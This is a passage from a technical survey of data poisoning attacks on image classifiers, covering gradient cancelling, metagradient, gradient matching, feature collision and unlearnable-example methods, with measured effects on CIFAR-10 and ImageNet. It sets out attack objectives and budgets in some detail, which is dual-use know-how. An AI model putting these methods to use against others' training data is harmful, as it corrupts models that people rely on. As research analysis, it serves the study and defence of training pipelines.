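A victim is not safe just because an attacker fails to reach one target. Halving all the weights of a linear classifier without regularisation changes the threshold τ but leaves every prediction the same, because only the sign of ⟨w, x⟩ matters. Halving the weights reduced τ from 1.15 to 0.54 for the ten-class logistic regression target on MNIST, and from 0.98 to 0.42 for the convolutional network.

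As the weights shrink towards zero, so does τ. The target in the earlier example needed at least 5% poison, but a scaled-down version with identical predictions needs less than 3%. If input values are unbounded, an attacker can therefore make two-class logistic regression give those predictions with any positive poison budget. However, the poisoned inputs must be very large, roughly 1/ε times the size of the average clean example x̃. For ordinary images, limits on pixel values may be a greater obstacle than τ.

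To prove that a budget is harmless, a defender would have to show that every harmful set of weights is out of reach, which is impractical to calculate for a deep network. The threshold can rule out reaching exact target weights, but an attack that falls short of them can still do damage. Lu and colleagues lowered accuracy with 3% poison even though their targets had thresholds of about 100% or more. However, *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* found a much smaller effect when poisoned images had to have valid pixel values. Xu and colleagues use τ more modestly, to estimate how hard it is to change the answer on a single input.

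### Imitating a harmful update

An attacker who can watch training as it happens can choose a harmful change to the current weights at each step and construct data whose gradient causes it, so the final weights do not need to be stationary. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, do this with gradient inversion, which others developed to reconstruct private training data from the gradients that participants share in distributed training.

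Their attacker knows the victim's current weights and estimates the clean gradient from a separate sample of similar data. For every batch, the attacker picks a harmful gradient and optimises new images so that their gradient approximates it. One choice of harmful gradient reverses the combined gradient, so that training increases the loss. Another, called Little is Enough, shifts each entry of the average clean gradient by a multiple of that entry's spread across clean examples.

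Images that produce a given harmful gradient may not exist. In the privacy setting, a solution must exist because real data produced the gradient. But a harmful gradient is an arbitrary list of numbers, 1.6 million for the convolutional network in this experiment, and a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values to adjust.

The results depended strongly on how the victim trained. With poison making up 1% of each batch, Little is Enough caused three of four runs with ordinary stochastic gradient descent to diverge, although every poisoned image had valid pixel values. Reversing the gradient slowed training slightly at most. With Adam, which rescales its updates and so prevents abrupt jumps, 1% poison lowered the best validation accuracy only from 67.1% to 66.3%. With 20% poison, the network still reached 62.1%, but took 22 passes over the data instead of 4. Attackers who could send harmful gradients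 directly reduced both kinds of training to random guessing at 1%, so having to work through images made the attacks much weaker.

The 1% is also not comparable with a 1% budget in a fixed dataset, because the attacker makes new images for every batch. Over 50 passes through the data, these would add up to about half the size of the clean training set. Access to the current weights is plausible in federated learning, where a server sends the model to participants in each round, but an attacker who posts images on the web for others to collect does not have it.

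El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, restrict the attacker further, to changing the labels of existing examples. The attacker still reads the weights in every round. To steer training towards chosen weights w_target, the attacker selects labels that minimise

⟨w_target − w_t, g⟩,

where g is the gradient of the batch after the changes. A gradient step moves the weights by −ηg, so a negative inner product means a step towards the target. For logistic regression with any number of classes, the best choice has a simple form: calculate how much each possible label change would lower the inner product, and make the most effective changes that the budget permits. This is optimal for one step but not necessarily for the whole of training. Their experiments concentrate on a version that opposes the clean gradient instead of steering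 towards a target.

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Neurons Die*, tried gradient inversion without access to the victim's current weights. They first trained a local model on examples in a damaging order, or rearranged its weights, so that many of its units would output zero for almost every input. Such units receive no gradient and stop learning. They then constructed images whose gradients pointed in the same direction as reference gradients calculated on the resulting model. They added 200 of these images, all labelled as the same digit, to the 60,000 MNIST training images. The victim started from its own random weights and trained on the shuffled data.

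After five passes over the data, accuracy was about 86–88% for most choices of digit, compared with 96% for clean training. A loss of eight to ten points from a poisoning budget of 0.33% would be remarkable, but the evidence is weak. Each condition was run only once. The only comparison was with clean training, so the results do not show whether 200 other unusual images with the same label would have done similar harm. Li and colleagues also did not report how many of the victim's units stopped responding.

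Accuracy also recovered to nearly the clean level when poison for all ten digits was added together, 2,000 images in total. Each digit makes up about a tenth of the test set, so a loss of this size followed by a sudden recovery could mean that the network was slow to learn one digit, not that it had lost the ability to learn. Longer training and results for each digit would help settle this.

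## How far can poisoning lower a deep network's overall accuracy?

An attacker can reduce a small network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.4% to 78% by replacing 2.5% of the training images, as *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* showed in 2025. In 2022, the best attack in a broad comparison lowered the accuracy of neural networks by 1 to 6 percentage points with a poisoning budget of 3%. Attackers who can slightly change every training image can reduce accuracy to the level of random guessing, but most of that damage disappears if even a fifth of the images are clean.

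### Adding 3% poison to a full dataset

Most earlier experiments had used linear models or small parts of a dataset, such as two digits or 1,000 images. In their 2022 paper, Lu and colleagues tested older attacks and their own, TGDA, on all ten classes of MNIST and CIFAR-10. They set aside 30% of the training images for validation, which left 42,000 clean training images for MNIST and 35,000 for CIFAR-10. A budget ε of 3% therefore meant adding 1,260 poisoned images to MNIST or 1,050 to CIFAR-10.

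The attacker knew the clean training data, the architecture and the training procedure, but not the test data. The table gives the drop in test accuracy, in percentage points, after retraining from scratch, and the attack's computing time. A negative drop means accuracy rose.

| Attack | Small convolutional network, MNIST | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 0.01 (no optimisation) | 0.16 (no optimisation) |
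| Zero-sum attack | −0.42 (63 hours) | not tested |
| Zero-sum attack with target weights | 0.06 (246 hours) | not tested |
| Back-gradient optimisation | 0.09 (2,153 hours) | not tested |
| MetaPoison | not tested | 2.05 (108 hours) |
| TGDA | 1.11 (75 hours) | 5.54 (162 hours) |

MetaPoison was designed for targeted attacks, so Lu and colleagues had to adapt it to lower overall accuracy. On MNIST, TGDA lowered accuracy about twelve times as much as back-gradient optimisation did, in roughly a thirtieth of the time. The drop was still smaller than the share of poisoned data, but on ResNet-18 it was nearly twice that share.

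In relative terms, TGDA had a similar effect on both networks, roughly doubling the number of test images they misclassified. The error rate rose from 0.87% to 1.98% for the MNIST network and from 5.05% to 10.59% for ResNet-18.

The CIFAR-10 results also depend on the setup. Lu and colleagues measured a 4.29-point drop in a small convolutional network with 69% clean accuracy. When Liao and colleagues ran TGDA with the same kind of solver in 2026, their own small network, with 64% clean accuracy, lost only 2.04 points. On MNIST, the two groups measured almost identical drops for a multilayer network, 1.50 and 1.48 points.

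### Why flipped labels and the zero-sum attack fail

Mislabelled images are the easiest poison to make because they require no optimisation. Adding mislabelled images equal to 3% of the clean training set lowered logistic regression's accuracy on MNIST by 1.52 points, but lowered the multilayer network's by only 0.05 and the convolutional network's by 0.01. When Lu and colleagues added as many mislabelled images as there were clean ones (ε = 100%), the two networks still lost only 0.10 and 0.07 points.

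A likely reason is that the right label can remain the most common one even when half of all labels are wrong. If the wrong labels on images of a 3 are spread evenly over the other nine digits, each wrong digit accounts for less than 6% of the labels on those images, so the network still does best by answering 3.

The zero-sum attack had worked on support vector machines, but it raised the MNIST convolutional network's accuracy from 99.13% to 99.55%. This is probably because the attack can increase the total loss while the loss on clean data stays low, as can also happen on linear models when the poisoning budget is small.

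For linear models, Koh and his co-authors found a remedy, which was to use target weights obtained by training on mislabelled data. This does not help here because mislabelled data hardly harm a neural network.

### Larger drops with gradient cancelling

In 2023, Lu and colleagues got better targets by directly corrupting the weights of a trained network, then used gradient cancelling to construct poison for them. The table gives the drop in accuracy at three budgets, with TGDA's result in brackets.

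| Victim | ε = 3% | ε = 10% | ε = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 9.55 (1.11) | 20.10 (1.31) | 23.80 (4.76) |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 13.73 (5.54) | 16.40 (6.28) | 18.33 (17.21) |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 13.22 (4.42) | 16.11 (6.52) | 20.15 (14.33) |

TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 100,000 training images. The clean ResNet-34 had an accuracy of 66.65% on it, so the attack removed about a fifth of that network's accuracy at a 3% budget. On both ResNets, gradient cancelling did most of its damage with the first 3%. Increasing the budget from 3% to 100% lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by only another 4.6 points.

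The choice of target weights also affects how far accuracy falls. Halving the target weights, which makes them easier to reach, increased the accuracy drop at a 3% budget from 9.55 to 12.03 points on the MNIST convolutional network. For logistic regression, the drop rose from 22.97 to 44.11 points.

### What happens when poison must be a valid image

The results in this table come from poisoned images whose pixel values were allowed to fall outside the valid range. In 2025, Engstrom and colleagues ran gradient cancelling on CIFAR-10 using only valid pixel values, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. They attribute the difference from the 2023 result to this restriction.

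When the poisoning budget is small, gradient cancelling needs poisoned samples with very large gradients. Very large pixel values help produce such gradients because the gradient with respect to the first layer's weights is proportional to the input. Limiting the pixel values rules out this method.

The regression model y = wx shows the effect. The clean points are again (1, 1) and (2, 2), but now neither the input nor the label of a poisoned point may exceed 2 in size. The point that pulls w down hardest is (2, −2), whose gradient is 4w + 4. The average clean gradient is 2.5w − 2.5, so training ends where

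2.5w − 2.5 + ε(4w + 4) = 0.

With ε = 3%, this gives w ≈ 0.91. Without the limits, the same budget could move w from 1 to any value.

Lu and colleagues had tested a similar restriction, but only on MNIST. At a 3% budget, clipping the poison to the range of the clean data reduced the accuracy loss from 9.55 to 5.87 points for the convolutional network and from 6.10 to 3.25 points for the multilayer network. The attack therefore kept more than half of its effect on these networks, whereas Engstrom and colleagues found that it lost almost all of its effect on CIFAR-10. The two groups used different networks and training procedures, which may explain part of the gap. Lu and colleagues did not report a clipped version of the 13.73-point attack.

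TGDA also has no explicit limit on pixel values, but its poison against neural networks looked much like genuine images. The attack worked better when the generator was first trained to reproduce clean images, lowering the MNIST convolutional network's accuracy by 1.11 points instead of 0.41.

### The metagradient attack

Engstrom and colleagues showed that an attacker can do serious damage with valid images. They split CIFAR-10's 60,000 images into 40,000 for training, 10,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. The attacker replaced 1,000 of the training images.

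Poisoning lowered the modified ResNet-9's accuracy by 14.4 percentage points, nearly six times the percentage of the data that was poisoned. This left it less accurate than a single-layer network trained on clean CIFAR-10, which reaches 83%.

When Engstrom and colleagues put the same poison into the training set of a standard version of the network, accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%. This 10.2-point drop is the better guide to the effect of a real attack, and it is still about four times the percentage of training data that was poisoned.

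The metagradient result is not directly comparable with the 13.73 points from gradient cancelling. The pixel limits differed, and the metagradient attacker could also turn labels into mixtures of classes, while the poison in the 2023 experiments kept its original labels. The metagradient attack is therefore not a clean-label attack, and a person checking the labels might notice some of the poison.

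The metagradient attack also replaced images instead of adding them. That probably matters little, since gradient cancelling lowered the MNIST convolutional network's accuracy by 9.62 points when it replaced randomly chosen images and by 9.55 when it added them. But ResNet-9 and ResNet-18 differ in size and training procedure, so these experiments don't show how much the metagradient attack would lower a ResNet-18's accuracy.

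Two attacks from 2026 did not produce a stronger result on a comparable test. Liao and colleagues' faster version of TGDA did less damage on CIFAR-10, and the large accuracy drops Li and colleagues reported on MNIST came from single runs.

### Perturbing every training image

People who publish photographs or artwork can turn them into unlearnable examples by adding faint noise to every image, so that a network trained on the images performs badly on clean ones. The noise usually changes each pixel by at most a set limit r, such as 8 of 255 brightness levels.

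Error-minimising noise makes the training images as easy as possible to fit. Write δ_i for the noise on image x_i, whose label is y_i. The data owner solves

minimise Σ ℓ((x_i + δ_i, y_i), w) over both w and the δ_i, with no entry of δ_i larger than r.

The network's weights and the noise are both chosen to minimise the same loss, so the owner can alternate between training the network for some steps and adjusting the noise to lower the loss further. A network that a victim later trains on these images quickly reaches a low loss, after which training does little to teach it what the images show.

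For error-maximising noise, the owner first trains a network on clean data and then keeps its weights w_c fixed:

maximise Σ ℓ((x_i + δ_i, y_i), w_c) over the δ_i, within the same limit.

This is the usual way to create adversarial examples, which are images changed slightly so that a trained network misclassifies them. Here the owner uses them as training data. The network's weights stay fixed while the owner computes the noise, so the owner doesn't have to solve a bilevel problem.

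In *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack*, Huang, Styborski and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images with each kind of noise. Its accuracy on clean test images was 32.5% after training with error-minimising noise and 12.5% with error-maximising noise, compared with 93.9% after training on clean images and 10% for random guessing.

The zero-sum approach also works when the attacker can perturb all the training images, although it fails at a 3% budget. When Lu and colleagues used a zero-sum version of TGDA this way, ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 16.65%. No clean training images remained on which the loss could stay low. Training took only 1.8 hours, but the attack did not limit the size of the perturbations.

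### Making the network linear

Neural tangent generalisation attacks, which Yuan and Wu introduced, bring back the convenience of convex training. They replace the network with a linear approximation around its starting weights w_0:

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w_0) + ∇_w f(x; w_0)ᵀ (w − w_0).

The approximation can still depend on the image x in a complicated way, but it is linear in the weights. Training it with a squared-error loss is therefore a convex problem.

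The neural tangent kernel describes how training on one image affects the output for another. For images x and x′, it is

k(x, x′) = the average of ∇_w f(x; w_0)ᵀ ∇_w f(x′; w_0) over random starting weights.

In a very wide network, this kernel barely changes during training, and a formula gives the average prediction at any time. Let K_train contain the kernel values between pairs of training images, and K_val those between validation and training images. After training for a time t with very small steps, the average predictions on the validation images are

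K_val K_train⁻¹ (I − e^(−t K_train)) Y,

where Y contains the training labels and t includes the learning rate. The data owner can now calculate the effect of the noise on these predictions without training a network. Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, describe how the attack follows the gradient of the validation loss with respect to the noise and keeps the noise within its limit.

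For the model f(x) = wx with w starting at zero, the kernel is x times x′. Suppose the only training point has input 2 and label 1. After long training, the formula predicts (1 × 2)/(2 × 2) × 1 = 0.5 at x = 1, which matches the trained model because training sets w to 1/2. If the owner changes the training input from 2 to 2.5, the prediction falls to 0.4.

Linearising the network does not make the owner's problem convex, because the kernel is a complicated function of the noise. It also replaces the Hessian, whose size grows with the square of the number of weights, with K_train, whose size grows with the square of the number of training images. For 50,000 images, K_train has 2.5 billion entries and takes up 10 gigabytes at four bytes each. For ImageNet's 1.2 million images, it would take up almost 6 terabytes.

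Hapuarachchi and Xiong cite a test in which tangent noise took 5.2 hours to generate, compared with about half an hour for error-maximising noise. Tangent noise also relies on a linear approximation that is exact only in the limit of infinite network width, so it may be less suitable for networks of ordinary size.

### Do networks learn a shortcut?

A common explanation for unlearnable examples is that the noise gives the network a shortcut, an easily learned pattern that reveals the label. Once the network learns this pattern, the training loss is low and the gradient is small, so the network learns little about the objects in the images. Test images do not contain the pattern, so the network classifies them poorly.

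A model with two features shows how this can happen. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is a real feature and x₂ is the noise. Every training example has x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a correct output of 1, or the negatives of all three. Gradient descent starting from zero weights ends at w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 0.3, which fits the training data perfectly. But on a clean test example with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the model returns 0.1 instead of 1.

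Hapuarachchi and Xiong report that Yu and colleagues found evidence for this explanation. Yu's team trained linear classifiers to predict an image's label from its noise alone, and these fitted more than 90% of the training examples for four types of noise, including tangent noise. The team then generated random patterns that a linear classifier could easily separate by class. These patterns also made images unlearnable, although no one had optimised them against a network.

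Hapuarachchi and Xiong repeated the linear test on complete images, because someone who collects the data would not have the noise separately. Logistic regression fitted only 48.0% of the clean CIFAR-10 training images. The table gives the percentage fitted for images with different kinds of noise, and the accuracy on clean test images of networks trained on the noisy ones. The ResNet-50 results come from Hapuarachchi and Xiong, who started from a pretrained network, and the ResNet-18 results come from Huang and colleagues.

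| Noise | Logistic regression, training images fitted | ResNet-50, test accuracy | ResNet-18, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent | 99.8% | 55.3% | not tested |
| Error-minimising | 100.0% | 30.8% | 32.5% |
| Error-maximising | 76.1% | 76.6% | 12.5% |
| Random separable patterns | 100% | 47.3% | 21.5% |
| One changed pixel | 100% | 32.2% | 27.2% |
| Autoregressive | 48.8% | 58.0% | 11.0% |

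Autoregressive noise can poison a network without providing a linear shortcut. Each pixel of the noise is computed from its neighbours by a rule that differs between classes. Logistic regression fits the poisoned images no better than clean ones, yet training on them lowers ResNet-18's accuracy almost to random guessing. A convolutional network can presumably learn such local rules easily, so the noise may still act as a nonlinear shortcut.

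The ranking of the methods depends heavily on the victim network. Error-maximising noise was among the most damaging on ResNet-18 but the least damaging on ResNet-50. Pretraining may have contributed to this difference, since a pretrained network has useful features before it is trained on the noise. Tangent noise did less damage than five of the seven other methods in Hapuarachchi and Xiong's full comparison, which also included an older autoencoder-based attack and a version of error-minimising noise designed to withstand adversarial training.

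Tangent noise is also easy to overcome. In adversarial training, the victim perturbs each image during training to make it harder to classify. With this method, a VGG19 network reached 83.4% accuracy on images with tangent noise, compared with about 85% on clean ones. Converting the images to greyscale or compressing them also weakens the noise.

Unlearnable examples are poor evidence for optimisation-based poisoning, because random patterns and single pixels also succeed. Huang and colleagues obtained even lower accuracy without training a surrogate network. They blurred the images of each class with a different random filter, then applied a second filter that partly restored them. The traces that remained reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 10.4%, the lowest of the nine methods they compared on CIFAR-10.

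### A share of clean images removes most of the effect

In the model with two features, the shortcut alone cannot fit the training data if any examples are clean. Clean examples have x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, so the model can fit both clean and noisy examples only with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. With enough training, it reaches these weights and ignores the noise completely. If only a small share of the examples are clean, this takes longer, but the final result is the same.

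Real networks show much the same pattern. Huang and colleagues applied eight kinds of noise to part of CIFAR-10, then trained ResNet-18 both on the mixture and on the clean part alone. The table gives the lowest and highest test accuracy across the eight kinds of noise.

| Share of images with noise | Training on all images | Training on the clean images alone |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 92.6–94.0% | 92.4% |
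| 40% | 91.2–92.7% | 91.7% |
| 60% | 89.9–90.9% | 87.8% |
| 80% | 85.7–88.1% | 77.4% |
| 100% | 10.4–32.5% | no clean images |

When 80% of the images contained noise, the network was 8 to 11 points more accurate than one trained only on the 10,000 clean images. A victim with only the clean images would therefore have gained accuracy by adding the 40,000 noisy ones, even though the noise was meant to make them useless. A λ of 80% is equivalent to a poison budget ε of 400%, far more than an outsider could normally supply.

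Error-minimising noise is equally ineffective at realistic budgets. When Lu and colleagues added images with this noise to CIFAR-10 at a 3% budget, ResNet-18 lost 0.19 points of accuracy, about the same as with flipped labels. The noise gives the network a shortcut, but this does not make it misclassify clean images when it can still learn from clean training data. TGDA and the metagradient attack do more damage because they optimise the poison for its effect on a network that also trains on clean data.

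### Larger datasets

Unlearnable examples also work on larger photographs. Huang and colleagues tested them on ImageNet-100, which contains 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. ResNet-18 reached 77.7% accuracy after clean training but only 2.0% after training on images with their partly restored blur, compared with 1% for random guessing. Error-minimising and error-maximising noise reduced accuracy to 6.3% and 8.2%, but generating this noise took so long that the researchers used only a fifth of the training images. The smaller dataset may therefore account for part of those two drops.

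Changing individual pixels was much less effective on ImageNet-100, where accuracy remained at 51.0% even with five altered pixels per image. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the victim's random cropping and resizing during training, which is common for ImageNet.

There is less evidence at larger scale for attackers who control only a few per cent of the data. The largest-scale test among the three main attacks is gradient cancelling on TinyImageNet, where accuracy dropped by 13.22 points, but the pixel problem casts doubt on that result. Lu and colleagues considered TGDA too computationally demanding for datasets such as ImageNet, and Engstrom and colleagues tested their poisoning attack on CIFAR-10.

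Poisoning the full ImageNet with metagradients would take much more computation than the CIFAR-10 attack. At a budget of 2.5%, the attacker would have to optimise 30,000 images. At the common size of 224 by 224 pixels, these contain about 4.5 billion adjustable values, roughly 1,500 times as many as in the CIFAR-10 attack. Each update would also require several complete ImageNet training runs.

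## Can poisoning change a network's answer on one chosen input?

An attacker can often make a network mislabel one chosen image by slightly altering at most 1% of the training images, even when the victim trains from scratch. The strongest attack described here succeeded in about 79% of trials in a large test on CIFAR-10, although some images were much harder to attack than others.

### Why one answer is easier to move than many

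An overparameterised model has more weights than it needs to fit its training data, so its outputs for some other inputs can change without affecting that fit. For example, a linear model with three weights might be trained on two inputs, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The training data fix the first two weights, say at 1 each, but not the third. Changing the third weight from 0 to −2 moves the output for the input (0.6, 0, 0.8) from 0.6 to −1, which flips its class. Both training outputs stay the same, and the output for an input like (0.8, 0.6, 0.05) changes by only 0.1.

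An attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy cannot rely on this freedom, because most test inputs resemble clean training examples that keep the network's answers from changing. When Huang and colleagues adapted MetaPoison, their targeted attack, to lower overall accuracy, the error rate rose by only a few percentage points.

Success also falls as the attacker adds targets. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) altered 1% of CIFAR-10 and succeeded 90% of the time with one target, 65% with two and 36% with four. Accuracy on other images fell by about 0.1 points.

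In these clean-label attacks, the attacker usually alters images already in the dataset, from the class they want the target to be mistaken for. Budgets are stated as fractions of the whole training set.

### Frozen features make training convex again

Poisoning is easiest when the victim trains only a linear last layer on top of a frozen, pretrained network. The frozen layers turn an image x into a list of numbers φ(x), called its features.

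Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, attacked such victims with feature collision. To make a network label a particular fish x_t as a dog, the attacker starts from a photograph of a dog, x_b, and solves

minimise ‖φ(x) − φ(x_t)‖² + β‖x − x_b‖² over x.

The first term moves the poisoned image's features towards those of the fish. The second keeps its pixels close to the original photograph, so a person still labels it a dog. The number β sets the balance between the two terms.

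The victim then trains the last layer to label the poisoned image as a dog. If the resulting boundary lies at a distance m from the poison in feature space, every image whose features are within m of the poison's is also classified as a dog. The fish's features are almost the same as the poison's, so the fish is usually classified as a dog too, without the attacker having to differentiate through training.

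Shafahi and colleagues tested this by adding one poisoned image to 1,800 training photographs of dogs and fish. They repeated the attack for each of the 1,099 test images and succeeded every time, while average accuracy fell by 0.2 points from 99.5%. Adding the poison rotated the decision boundary by 23 degrees on average. An earlier attack based on influence functions succeeded 57% of the time on the same task.

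The perfect score depended partly on the task. The network produced 2,048 features per image, more than the number of training images, so the last layer could fit every image, including the poison. Xu and colleagues later tested feature collision on a frozen ResNet-18 with 2,500 training images from CIFAR-10. The attack succeeded on 28.4% of the targets they expected to be easy and 1.2% of those they expected to be hard. ResNet-18 has only 512 features, so its last layer is not guaranteed to fit the poison, which may partly explain the lower success rates.

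### Surrounding the target

A collision in one network's feature space may not be a collision in another's. Forcing a close match across several networks also tends to leave visible traces of the target in the poisoned images. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, therefore loosened the requirement. Their attacker places several poisoned images around the target in feature space, so that its features are a weighted average of theirs:

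φ(x_t) = Σ c_j φ(x_j), where the weights c_j are non-negative and add up to 1.

Any linear classifier that gives all the poisoned images one label must then give the target the same label. For two classes, let the classifier's score be v·φ(x) + b, with a positive score meaning "ship". The target's score is

v·φ(x_t) + b = Σ c_j (v·φ(x_j) + b),

an average of positive numbers. If two poisoned images have scores of 1 and 3 and the target lies halfway between them, its score is 2. The poisoned images themselves can be far from the target.

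The region enclosed by the poisoned images is called a convex polytope. Zhu and colleagues adjusted both the images and the weights c_j to minimise the distance between the target and the polytope, summed over 18 surrogate networks. They used five altered ship images in a training set of 500 to make the victim label a frog as a ship. Across eight victim networks, the attack's success rate was close to or above 50% in most cases, while the rate for feature collision never exceeded 50%.

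Once the target is just inside the polytope, this method gives the attacker no reason to move it further in, even though a small difference between networks can put it outside again. *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) fixed this by setting every c_j to 1/k for k poisoned images, which pulls the target towards the centre. This change also removed the slowest part of the calculation, cutting the time to make five poisoned images from 1,002 minutes to 47.

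Increasing the number of poisoned images from three to ten raised the attack's success rate from 28% to 57.75%. The choice of classes had less effect. A variant of the attack succeeded in 40.83% of trials across all 90 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, compared with 47.25% for frogs labelled as ships.

Aghakhani and colleagues also targeted an object instead of a single photograph. They took pictures of a car from five angles and centred the poison on the average of the pictures' features. The victim network then mislabelled 49.56% of pictures from other angles, over 16 percentage points more than when the attacker used one picture.

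### When the victim adjusts every layer

Feature collision is much less reliable when the victim continues to train every layer of a pretrained network. Shafahi and colleagues made one poisoned frog image whose features closely matched those of an aeroplane image, then retrained the network. The earlier layers changed so that the poisoned frog's features moved back to those of the other frogs, while the aeroplane's features stayed where they were and the decision boundary barely moved.

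To make the poison harder to separate from the target, they blended a copy of the target at 30% opacity into each of 50 different poisoned images. This made the network label a bird as a dog about 60% of the time. The attack also made the network label aeroplanes as frogs, succeeding on 53% of random targets and on 70% of the 50 aeroplanes the clean network was least confident about.

Zhu and colleagues instead surrounded the target in the feature spaces of several layers at once. The attack's success rate rose from almost zero to more than 60% on victim networks that shared an architecture with one of the surrogates.

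MetaPoison did better than the blended images in Shafahi and colleagues' setting. It succeeded every time with about 25 altered images out of 50,000, and it didn't need to blend a faint copy of the target into them. The poisoned images also did not collide with the target in feature space, which shows that poisoning can change a network's answer without such a collision.

### MetaPoison: poison for every stage of training

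A victim that trains from scratch has no useful features at the start, and its final features depend on the run. In Huang and colleagues' tests, feature collision never succeeded against such victims. MetaPoison makes up for unrolling only two training steps by using many networks:

1. Prepare 24 surrogate networks and stop each at a different stage of training, about one pass over the data apart.
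2. Copy each network, train the copy for two steps on data that include the poison, and measure its loss on the target with the attacker's label.
3. Average the 24 losses, differentiate the average with respect to the poisoned pixels, and adjust the pixels within the permitted limits.
4. Train every surrogate for one more pass. Restart any that has finished training from new random weights, then return to step 2.

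The attack repeats this 60 times. Because the surrogates are at different stages, the poison has to help the attacker early in training as well as late. Reusing the same random starts instead of drawing new ones lowered success from 60% to 51%.

In one test, the simulated networks on average still classified the target correctly after two training steps, even with the finished poison. But the poison pushed them slightly towards the wrong label, and many such pushes added up over a full training run.

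Huang and colleagues altered 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, changing pixels by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels and shifting colours slightly. The attack's success rate ranged from 40% to 90% across architectures and class pairs, and was 72% for making a ResNet-20 label a bird as a dog.

These victims did not use data augmentation by default. When Geiping and colleagues later compared attacks on ResNet-18 with augmentation, MetaPoison succeeded 42.5% of the time. They estimated that the attack takes as much computation as nearly 9,000 passes over the training data.

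### Gradient matching

If labels did not have to be correct, the attacker could add the target to the training data with the attacker's chosen label. Each training step that used it would push the network towards that answer. Geiping and colleagues' attack, gradient matching, alters correctly labelled images so that training on them pushes the network in nearly the same direction.

The attacker trains one network on clean data, or downloads one, and keeps its weights w fixed. Let

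a = ∇_w ℓ((x_t, y_adv), w)

be the gradient from the target with the attacker's label, and let

p = Σ ∇_w ℓ((x_i + δ_i, y_i), w)

be the sum of the gradients from the poisoned images, where δ_i is the change to image x_i. The attacker solves

minimise 1 − ⟨a, p⟩ / (‖a‖ ‖p‖) over the δ_i, within the pixel limit.

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so the objective is zero when they point the same way. Gradient cancelling, described earlier, also has to match a gradient's length, but this objective ignores length because it varies enormously during training. On ResNet-18, matching both length and direction reduced the success rate from 91.25% to 61.25%, although matching both worked better on very narrow networks.

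The attacker runs 250 optimisation steps from each of eight random sets of changes and keeps the set with the best alignment. Each step uses only the poisoned images and the target, and requires no inverse Hessian or simulated training.

### Why alignment lowers the attacker's loss

Suppose the victim takes a step of size η along the gradient g of its whole training loss. Let ℓ_adv be the loss on the target with the attacker's label, and let S limit how fast its gradient can change. Then

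ℓ_adv(w − ηg) ≤ ℓ_adv(w) − η⟨a, g⟩ + (S/2) η²‖g‖².

The middle term lowers the attacker's loss if a and g point in similar directions. It outweighs the last term whenever

η < 2 cos θ ‖a‖ / (S‖g‖),

where θ is the angle between them. With cos θ = 0.1, ‖a‖ = 2, ‖g‖ = 1 and S = 10, any learning rate below 0.04 is small enough. The alignment can therefore be weak as long as the steps are small. Geiping and colleagues proved that if the steps stay small enough and the cosine stays above some positive number from some point on, the gradient of the attacker's loss shrinks to zero.

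The attack does not guarantee these conditions, because it aligns the gradients at one set of weights and the victim network passes through many others during training. An exact copy of the target with the wrong label would match the target's gradient at all of them, but the pixel limit and the clean labels rule that out.

The attack also aligns only the poison's gradient, whereas the condition concerns the whole training gradient, most of which comes from clean data. With 1% of the data poisoned, if the clean data's gradient opposes the attacker's direction, the average poisoned image must contribute more than 99 times as much along that direction as the average clean image contributes against it. This may become easier late in training, when the network fits most clean images well and their gradients are small. Geiping and colleagues found that the alignment stayed positive, on average,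 throughout training in a poisoned ResNet-18, but turned negative after the early stages in a clean network.

Even if the conditions hold, the attacker's loss may settle at a stationary point where the network still labels the target correctly. The proof also assumes plain gradient descent, while real victims train with random batches and often momentum. The argument explains why the attack can work, but experiments are needed to measure how often it does.

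### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Geiping and colleagues compared four attacks on CIFAR-10 with a 1% budget. For each attack, they chose ten targets and trained eight new victims per target. The table gives the percentage of victims that assigned the attacker's label to the target.

| Attack | Six-layer network, pixel limit 32 | ResNet-18, pixel limit 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 86.25% | 90.00% |
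| Bullseye polytope | 78.75% | 3.75% |
| Feature collision | 52.50% | 1.25% |
| MetaPoison | 35.00% (limit 16) | 42.50% |

The two feature-based attacks worked on the shallow network but almost never on the deeper one. The researchers put the attacks' original objectives into their own optimisation procedure, so the results differ from those of gradient matching mainly because of the objective.

The attacker also has to account for data augmentation. Gradient matching succeeded every time on ResNet-18 without augmentation, but only 32.5% of the time when the victim randomly cropped and flipped its images. Applying similar random changes while computing the poison raised the success rate to 91.25%.

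Geiping and colleagues poisoned a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on ImageNet by altering 0.05% of the images, changing each pixel value by at most 8. The attack succeeded 80% of the time. It started from a publicly available network and took less than four GPU-hours, whereas they estimated that MetaPoison would need over 500 GPU-days.

These results are less precise than those on CIFAR-10 because they come from ten targets with one victim each, which gives a standard error of about 13 points. The budget is also a large share of one class. ImageNet has 1,000 classes with roughly 1,200 images each, so 0.05% of the dataset is about 600 images, or half of the class being altered. On CIFAR-10, a 1% budget is a tenth of one class. An outsider who contributes a few images to a large collection would control a much smaller share.

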